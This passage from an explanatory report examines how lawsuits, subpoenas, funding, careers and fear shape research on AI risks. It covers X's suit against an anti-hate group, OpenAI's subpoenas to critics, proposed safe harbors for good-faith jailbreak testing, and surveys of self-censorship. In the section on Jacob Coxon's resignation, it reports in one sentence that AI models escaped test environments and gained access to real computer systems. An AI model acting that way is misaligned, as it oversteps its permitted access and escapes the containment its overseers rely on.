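X did not sue for defamation. A company as prominent as X would then have had to prove that a statement about it was false, and that the speaker knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. A contract claim requires no proof of falsehood. If X could recover lost advertising revenue by proving only that the centre had broken X's terms, it could make a researcher pay for the effects of an accurate report.

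Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group* quotes his conclusion that "this case is about punishing" the centre for its unflattering research. He also applied California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which allows early dismissal of weak claims aimed at someone's speech.

X appealed. Its lawyers argued that Breyer had turned "vanilla" claims for economic loss into a defamation case that X had never brought, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). They have a point about the form of the case, because people who break a contract can normally expect to pay for the losses they cause. But the advertisers who left over the centre's reports were responding to its conclusions, and X would not have lost them if the centre had scraped the posts and published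 nothing.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their decision. A ruling that true reports cannot give rise to such damages would protect other researchers widely. If the judges find only that X described its losses badly, another platform could bring a similar claim with a better account of its losses from scraping.

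X has so far lost, but the centre has had to defend itself for more than three years. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that X has also sued, says it has spent millions of dollars fighting the company. A group can win in one court and still have to pay lawyers in others. In December 2025 an appeals court let X continue its cases against Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

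A defendant who wins under California's anti-SLAPP law can usually recover legal fees, but not the staff time spent on the case. For a group without that protection, a 5% risk of a lawsuit that costs $2 million to defend raises the expected cost of publishing a report by $100,000, even if the group is certain to win. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has published investigations of several companies since it was sued, but a smaller organisation might have decided that it could not afford to publish another.

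### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also put pressure on people it has not sued. In American civil cases, each side can send a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, to people outside the lawsuit. The recipient can object, and a judge may narrow the demand, but the recipient must first read it, preserve the documents and respond.

OpenAI used its subpoena power in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who had sued over its move away from nonprofit control. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees. Encode also received a subpoena. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California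 bill that Encode supported. The bill required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Calvin spoke about the subpoena to the San Francisco Standard for a September report, but he waited until October, after the governor had signed the bill, to give a fuller account because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow the bill.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. Johnston said that in practice OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* cites NBC News reporting that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

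OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also said that serving subpoenas through a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Calvin argued that OpenAI's proposals could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements by treating companies that had signed certain federal or European agreements as compliant.

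Kwon's explanation is reasonable as it applies to Encode's funding. The group chose to take part in the lawsuit, and a company is entitled to ask whether its opponent is paying for supposedly independent support. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed every private message about a state bill that was not at issue in Musk's case. Those messages might have revealed coordination with a competitor, but asking about money would have been more direct. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered if OpenAI had simply asked.

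OpenAI also based some of its suspicions on weak evidence. It suspected a link between Musk and another critical group, CANI, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

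Some of OpenAI's own staff had doubts. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get" the company but thought it could fight him with public information.

Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. Calvin told Goldman in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded since, so OpenAI seems to have gained nothing from Encode. Calvin still called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage of the subpoena. Johnston is the only source for this, but a nonprofit without insurance would have to pay for any future lawsuit itself.

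The demands could also frighten people who never received one. A former employee who had spoken to The Midas Project in confidence would have had reason to fear that OpenAI would find out, and others might decide not to talk to the group. A broad request would cause this harm even if OpenAI's lawyers were interested only in Musk, who lost at trial in 2026.

### Safe harbors for good-faith testing

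Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two binding promises in advance. The first is a legal safe harbor. A company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting weaknesses. It would treat the testing as authorized under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

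The second promise, a technical safe harbor, deals with account bans. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid other people's private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The companies' promises could not protect researchers from criminal law, which in some places forbids creating certain images even as a test.

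This proposal is difficult for companies because a criminal and a researcher can type the same prompt. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would claim to be researchers too. The legal promise largely avoids this problem because conduct is judged afterwards, so someone who sold a working attack would lose protection. That approach is harder to apply to accounts, since a company that waits for proof of bad intent may act too late.

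Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers beforehand. Each body would have its own access keys, so the company could trace misuse to that body. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for some of Meta's social media data. But an independent tester such as Southen might struggle to find a sponsor, and a company could still choose only friendly institutions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies that do not want to share control over access set up an independently reviewed appeals process instead.

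In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues published a further proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, for handling the flaws testers find. They called for standard flaw reports, company reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a tester who reports it to a single developer may leave the rest exposed.

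Some companies had safe harbors before the 2024 proposal, but these covered traditional security problems, such as break-ins to other people's accounts, and not jailbreaks or tests for hate speech and misinformation. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gives little protection to a researcher with an embarrassing result, because the company could withdraw the safe harbor by deciding that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

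After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the limits unclear because, for example, the word "academic" might exclude journalists, artists and small nonprofits. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still urged developers and governments to introduce safe harbors for good-faith research and auditing. It proposed protecting auditors only if they followed established best practices, and warned against a "liability gap" in which nobody would be responsible for harm.

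Testers who fall outside a company's safe harbor can still lose their accounts or face a claim for breach of contract, even if they work carefully. Even the full proposal would not have helped Encode or The Midas Project, because it would stop a company from suing people over their tests of its models, but not from demanding its critics' documents in a lawsuit against someone else.

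## How do funding and careers shape which warnings get published?

A company or a philanthropic funder can change what the public learns about AI without suing or dismissing anyone. Researchers decide what to study, where to apply for money, whom to work with and where they hope to work next. If enough of them make similar choices, published research will give a distorted picture. Most measurements of this effect cover company money and research on present harms, such as bias and misinformation. The dispute over philanthropic money mainly concerns catastrophic risk.

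### Decisions made before a study starts

Studying how people use AI can cost far more than testing models. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about the obstacles to research with human participants. One interviewee had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, using neuroscience methods, but lost a major grant and could not find the estimated $300,000. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Researchers with small budgets will therefore tend to test models rather than people, and may miss harms that appear only in users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

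Survey respondents rated barriers to such work from 0 to 4, giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and the effect on their careers only 0.9. Lack of time and money seems to hold back this kind of research more than career worries do. But the survey had no question about criticising companies or funders, and the average does not show how people who depend on one supervisor are affected. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

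Universities also have much less computing power than companies. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google has spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. Academics who want to study the largest systems, or the people who use them, often need a company's help.

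A company that provides this help can limit what researchers can find. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta and outside academics studied how Meta's platforms affected the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a later project on teenagers' well-being, four outside laboratories could not ask which posts the teenagers had seen. Meta's own researchers had found that teenagers with body image problems saw about three times as much content related to eating disorders as other teenagers. The outside laboratories were free to publish their results, but they lacked the data needed to detect such a harm.

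Researchers can also favour a result through their choice of threshold for statistical significance. By convention, they call an effect significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta used a looser threshold of 10% in a study of benefits to well-being. In the election project, researchers found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump. The probability of chance producing an effect that large was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes at once, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. It would have met the 10% threshold. Such corrections are good practice, and two studies do not establish a pattern, but a bias would arise if a company's researchers routinely applied stricter thresholds to harms than to benefits.

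The hope of a job can have a similar influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. A student who hopes to join them has a reason to avoid embarrassing a likely employer. Researchers may also soften a report to keep a collaborator. METR has acknowledged omitting some unflattering claims about companies when the claims were both weakly supported and marginal.

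### How selection changes what readers see

Suppose researchers complete 100 equally sound studies of AI products, 30 of them unfavourable. Company reviewers approve 90% of the favourable studies for publication and 50% of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 63 favourable studies and 15 unfavourable ones, so 19% of the published studies are unfavourable, compared with 30% of all those completed.

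The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two pass rates, which are 50% for unfavourable studies and 90% for favourable ones. The completed studies include 30 unfavourable ones for every 70 favourable ones, or odds of 0.43. Review multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.9, which lowers them to 0.24. If reviewers blocked half of all studies regardless of their findings, readers would learn less, but the odds would stay at 0.43.

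The effects of successive filters multiply. If half of the unfavourable studies had never begun, because nobody would pay for them or supply the data, reviewers would have received only 15 and passed seven or eight. The unfavourable share would have fallen to about 11%. An investigator who compared the company's drafts with its published papers would detect the effect of review but miss the studies that never began.

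Unfavourable studies can also be more likely than favourable ones to reach the public. If journalists, donors and politicians reward alarm, 90% of the unfavourable studies might get through and only 50% of the favourable ones. Readers would then see 27 unfavourable studies out of 62, or 44%, and would think the products more dangerous than the full body of research suggests.

If the same studies had to pass both filters, the two biases would cancel out. About 45 studies would pass, and 30% of them would be unfavourable. But the filters probably affect studies on different subjects. A company may hold back a study of bias in its hiring tool while newspapers widely cover a forecast of human extinction, so the public could hear too little about the first danger and too much about the second.

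Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research they approve for publication, including for OpenAI's disputed economic research. Researchers have instead measured what they can see, such as who received company money and which subjects appear in print.

### Company money and academic researchers

The best-known early count of academics' financial ties to technology companies is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares the companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. If past jobs and student fellowships also count, 32 had some financial tie.

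Another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics gave too little information about their funding to be classified, so the share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

In the same data, 48 of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind and whose funding was known had received company money, which is also 58%. Companies were therefore no more likely to have funded people who wrote about ethics than AI researchers in general. That fits a general interest in AI among companies at least as well as an effort to win over critics.

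Abdalla and Abdalla argue that applicants adapt their plans to what a funder is likely to support, whatever the funder intends. They do not say that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they point out that the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through documents released in lawsuits. Their count shows how widespread the opportunity for influence was, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors later wrote.

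A newer study comes closer to that question, though it covers social media rather than AI safety. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether each author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with their staff. It found a recent tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have learned of one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

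Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such ties, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of all company support, measured in years. But the same people often judge other scientists' work. About a third of the papers that had an academic editor went to one with company ties. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues calculated that about 80% of the papers had a link to industry through an author, editor or reviewer. A paper counts toward that figure even if its only link is one reviewer who once worked with a Microsoft employee. The figure also relies on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named and may not be typical.

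Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread content. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users over research that blames products. Other scientists cited the platform papers about twice as often, so a lack of scientific interest does not easily explain why there were fewer of them.

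Even so, the study cannot show whether company money drew scientists towards misinformation or companies chose scientists who already worked on it. A stronger test would compare what researchers published after narrowly winning a company grant with what others published after narrowly missing one.

Companies also influence AI research in general. Gnewuch and Ruas read the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. In those years, 12% of company-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may have supplied computing power that improved the work, or picked researchers who would have done well anyway.

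Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at authors' employers instead of grants. They found that 28% of papers since 2000 on language processing, the field behind chatbots, had at least one author from a company. In 2024, the share was more than a third. Neither study separates research on AI's risks from research on making AI more capable.

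### Which risks companies and universities write about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) directly compares research subjects. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that arise once people are using a product.

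Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these risks. These percentages are based on totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
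| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The largest gaps between companies and universities are in misinformation and medicine. If the companies had written about misinformation as often as the universities did, they would have published about 23 papers on it instead of eight. But they devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, and about the same share to persuasion and audits. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because invented facts make a product worse for paying customers. Several of the other counts are too small to support any conclusion.

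Safety research overall made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% at the universities. The companies concentrated on aligning models with their developers' intentions and testing them before release, while university researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias. Companies may therefore be more interested in research on catastrophic risk than in research on present harms.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model as the main source of danger and gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes, but their data do not test either cause. They counted published papers, so a subject that company researchers never studied looks the same as one whose papers the company held back. A keyword search also misses relevant work that uses other words. The universities' share was also only 6%, perhaps because companies hold most of the data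 on how people use AI.

The Sloan, Omidyar and Patrick J. McGovern foundations paid for the study. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the McGovern foundation has committed $73.5 million to "AI for humanity". Readers who discount company-funded research have reason to ask what these foundations hoped to learn. The study's conclusion, that outsiders need more access to companies' data, would suit a foundation that supports public-interest research.

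### Dependence on a few philanthropic funders

Researchers funded by donations can criticise AI companies without taking money from them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch public information for signs that AI is escaping human control, recommends philanthropic funding for this reason. It also warns that donors are not accountable to voters and can withdraw their money faster than governments change. Donors who care about AI safety are mostly in the United States, with Britain second, and have their own assumptions about which risks matter and how soon they will arrive. Those assumptions could affect what such a body looks for and how it describes its findings.

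A group with few funders risks more of its budget by offending one of them. Losing one of ten equal donors would cut the budget by a tenth, while losing one of two would cut it by half. Staff at a group with two donors might avoid a subject long before either donor complained about it.

Some donors also have a stake in the companies that these groups assess. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, an article in a partisan newsletter, lists grants recommended in 2025 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The grants include $516,000 for Encode, the policy group that OpenAI subpoenaed, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. A grant recipient could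 reasonably wonder whether harsh criticism of Anthropic would hurt its next application.

In one prominent case, those ties did not keep grant recipients quiet. In September 2026, people at Encode and the AI Futures Project were among the first to spread Jacob Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives. A sceptic of the funders could reply that a general warning about AI does them little harm, or that stricter rules would favour large companies such as Anthropic. Criticism of the funders' own judgment, or of Anthropic alone, would be a harder test of the groups' independence.

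Other researchers have complained about the culture that this money supports. Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and careers. Bo and colleagues summarise critics who say that AI safety's links to the movement have made the field's thinking uniform and shut out people outside the movement. At a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, one interviewee felt that the safety side had the advantage because "the safety groups have money and presence". This complaint is about who gets heard and does not establish that anyone withheld a criticism for fear of losing a grant. Direct evidence would have to come from people who dropped a critical paper before a funding decision, and they would risk their next grant by saying so.

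Researchers who study AI's present harms have some newer funders to try. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* describes Current AI, which began with $400 million in 2025, and Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. Both aim to steer AI towards the public interest. But the paper identifies no major funder of AI in poorer countries that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its money, so researchers who want to check whether those systems work may still struggle to find support.

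### Rewards for alarm

Donors who fear a catastrophe are likely to fund people who expect one. A group that concluded the danger was small would weaken the case for its own funding, as would a tobacco company's scientist who concluded that smoking causes cancer. Journalists have reason to prefer a warning of extinction to a study that found nothing, and politicians who want new rules need frightening examples.

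A company can also pay for criticism of a competitor. Google once dismissed attacks by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, by saying that Oracle funded the group and would benefit if Google suffered. Abdalla and Abdalla write that Google was accepting their argument that a funder's interests can distort research. The argument applies equally to a safety group whose donors want AI development to slow down.

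The social media study suggests that companies' data and publicity can draw attention to a paper, as alarm can. Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention as independent ones, including in the news and in policy documents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not record whether the findings were alarming, so their result cannot show whether the press prefers bad news.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

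On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

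Within days of Coxon's warning, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Coxon was not solely responsible for this response, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had escaped test environments and gained access to real computer systems. But Coxon, an unknown employee, had drawn more public attention to the danger than years of earlier warnings.

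Coxon did this without revealing anything secret. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would push companies to cut corners. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private. His case supports the view that the public rewards alarm, because his forecast spread further than most documented findings do. It also supports the opposite view, that a widely held concern had stayed inside the industry until someone was willing to quit over it.

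Critics of Jacob Coxon focused on who had helped him. David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation, pointed out that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's announcement. Amuse on X added that the first three people to repost it with comments, all within 15 minutes, worked for AI policy or forecasting groups. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the episode a media operation by effective altruists, though he thought Coxon's alarm "seems heartfelt" (Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*).

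Some of this is well supported. Someone must have briefed the Journal in advance, and Coxon says he sought advice from friends and people in AI safety after deciding to leave. Those people then spread his message. That amounts to planned publicity, which is normal for anyone who wants a resignation noticed. There is much less evidence for the larger claim that a network staged the resignation to obtain rules that favour big companies. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

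Coxon's history is more mixed than Goertzel's description of him as a long-time believer in AI doom who went to work for the companies and then chose his moment. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, at school, and later joined London's "rationalists", an intellectual community that overlaps with effective altruism. But a former colleague told Hindustan Times that he was a "normal researcher", and he had resisted when a friend tried to talk him out of pretraining work.

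There is little evidence that Coxon made his forecast for money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, Free Press Journal reports. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if governments slowed AI development. He did gain fame, and perhaps future work with the groups that promoted him. None of this settles whether his forecast is right. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but questioned his claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

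The attacks could still discourage others. An employee who asks safety groups for advice before resigning now has reason to expect accusations of a plot, and any ties to rationalists or effective altruists may become part of the coverage. But without such help, an unknown researcher's public warning might reach almost nobody.

Some Anthropic employees spoke publicly without leaving the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He also put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

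## How much research has been changed or abandoned?

Nobody has measured how much research on AI's risks people have changed or abandoned out of fear. In surveys of American scientists in general, many respondents say they have changed or dropped work. The few surveys of AI company staff provide much weaker evidence.

Unlike a cancelled grant, which appears in a database, or a dismissal, which the employee can describe to a reporter, a decision not to propose a study usually leaves no record, and the only person who knows about it may not want to talk. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) studied scientists whose grants had come under attack in Congress. Three refused to take part because they feared someone would subpoena the data, while another eight were openly enthusiastic about the study. Fear therefore lowers a survey's estimate and grievance raises it, and it is impossible to tell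 from the answers alone which effect is stronger.

It is also hard to say which changes count as chilling effects. Scientists often adjust their plans to suit funders, and Kempner treated a change as self-censorship only if the scientist blamed the political controversy for it.

### Surveys of American scientists

SciOPS, a survey panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, carried out the January 2026 survey that Matias cites. Two of the survey's researchers, Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson, describe the results in an article republished on Techdirt as *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. They and their colleagues drew a random sample from the panel and received answers from 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields including biology, chemistry, public health, geography, civil engineering and computer science.

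The survey asked whether respondents had censored themselves since January 2025 because they were concerned about consequences for their work or career. The answers were:

- 55% had edited keywords in research proposals.
- 47% had reframed their research.
- 43% had told students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public.
- 36% had abandoned plans for at least one project (Welch and Johnson write "topics").

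The 36% figure is based on 280 answers, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 42%. It is also a share of scientists, not of research. If each scientist had planned five projects and those 36% each gave up one, about 7% of planned projects would have been abandoned.

Lost funding may explain part of this result. In the same survey, 56% said their research funding had fallen, and someone who loses a grant may drop a project because there is nobody left to work on it. The question asked about fear of consequences, but respondents could easily have counted a lost grant as a consequence. Also, 85% of respondents called the changes in science policy "very negative". That might be because angry scientists were more likely to respond, or because most scientists were angry.

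The results cover science in general. Even if the six fields had supplied equal numbers of respondents, only about 47 would have been computer scientists, and few of those are likely to have studied AI's risks.

*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reports on a survey by Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research group, which collected 4,003 responses between 22 September and 17 November 2025. Overall, 20% of respondents ticked a statement that they had avoided certain topics in the past five years "due to changes in state law or policy". The share was 29% among those in the 21 states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender.

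The question's wording leaves out federal policy, so the 20% doesn't measure the effect of the NSF cuts or the visa policy. In response to separate questions, 8% of respondents said they had lost a federal grant in 2025, and 4% said they had looked for academic work abroad because of restrictions on their research.

Ruediger and colleagues also compared fields. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that the odds of having avoided a topic were twice as high for researchers in that field as for social scientists of the same gender and broad racial group.

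| Field | Respondents | Odds ratio for avoiding a topic | Share with less research money because of federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 266 | 2.24 | 45% |
| Nursing | 68 | 2.13 | 48% |
| Allied health | 140 | 1.90 | 51% |
| Communications | 171 | 1.49 | 37% |
| Computer science | 73 | 1.26 | 38% |
| Natural science | 517 | 0.97 | 55% |
| Engineering | 180 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Mathematics | 139 | 0.37 | 28% |

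The survey included only 73 computer scientists, so the true ratio for their field could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.4. The survey therefore can't show whether computer scientists avoid topics more or less than social scientists do. Natural scientists and engineers often lost money but were not unusually likely to avoid topics, which suggests that the question about state law measured something other than a shortage of funds.

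The survey's main weakness is its response rate of 3%. If researchers who had avoided a topic were a little more than twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 10% instead of the reported 20%. If fear made them half as likely to reply, the true share would be 33%.

According to Times Higher Education, the research group Bright Line Watch polled 760 political scientists during Trump's second term, and a fifth said they were not studying certain topics. More than half were avoiding social media and other public communication. Among those who were not US citizens, 78% were staying off social media, and many gave their immigration status as a reason.

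Some of this caution predates the current administration. al-Gharbi (2023) cites a national survey of college faculty in which 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications, and 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, which al-Gharbi coauthored, reports that right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. These questions differ too much from the SciOPS ones to calculate how much self-censorship has changed.

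### Surveys of people who work on AI

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the most striking figure for AI workers, though also one of the least reliable. In a poll by Movchan, a marketing agency, 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

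"AI worker" could mean a safety researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site. The question also combined worries about safety, capability and accuracy, so an engineer who once said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim would count. Staying silent in a meeting is also very different from abandoning a study.

The whistleblower support group AIWI has asked employees of the leading companies more directly. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gives some results of an early survey. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None were confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively. Unanimous answers usually come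 from a small or like-minded group. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has given AIWI money and volunteer help.

In *Call on AI companies*, which draws on interviews with insiders, one employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A survey that asked only about fear of being fired would miss this worry. Confidentiality agreements can also keep people from answering at all. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that staff bound by them may fear a breach if they share information with outside reviewers. A questionnaire from a whistleblowing group could worry them just as much.

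AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey on what keeps staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI from speaking up, and has promised to publish a report. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction might deter nervous employees from responding.

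AI researchers have answered much bigger surveys about their fears about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses 3,718 answers, and 1,489 people replied to a survey by the research group AI Impacts, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Adding a question to surveys of that size about whether respondents had dropped or softened a project, and why, would give a better estimate of how much AI research has been changed or abandoned than anything now available.

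For online-safety researchers, the best evidence is still the declarations in the visa lawsuit, but these describe individuals and can't show what share of researchers have changed or abandoned work. An anonymous survey of those most at risk would be difficult because the coalition that sued has so few foreign members in the United States that a respondent's field and type of university might identify them.

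### The scientists on a congressional list

Kempner's study of an earlier controversy shows better than any of these surveys how a specific threat affects the people named in it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research. Four of them concerned sexual behaviour. The House rejected the amendment by two votes. That October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and the next day a committee employee sent the agency the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list.

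The NIH reviewed every grant and defended them all in January 2004. No scientist lost any money, so any later change in what they studied was a response to the threat rather than to a cut.

Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists for about an hour each between October 2005 and June 2006 to learn how they had reacted. She used their answers to write a survey and sent it to all 162 scientists involved in the controversy. By October 2006, 82 had completed it.

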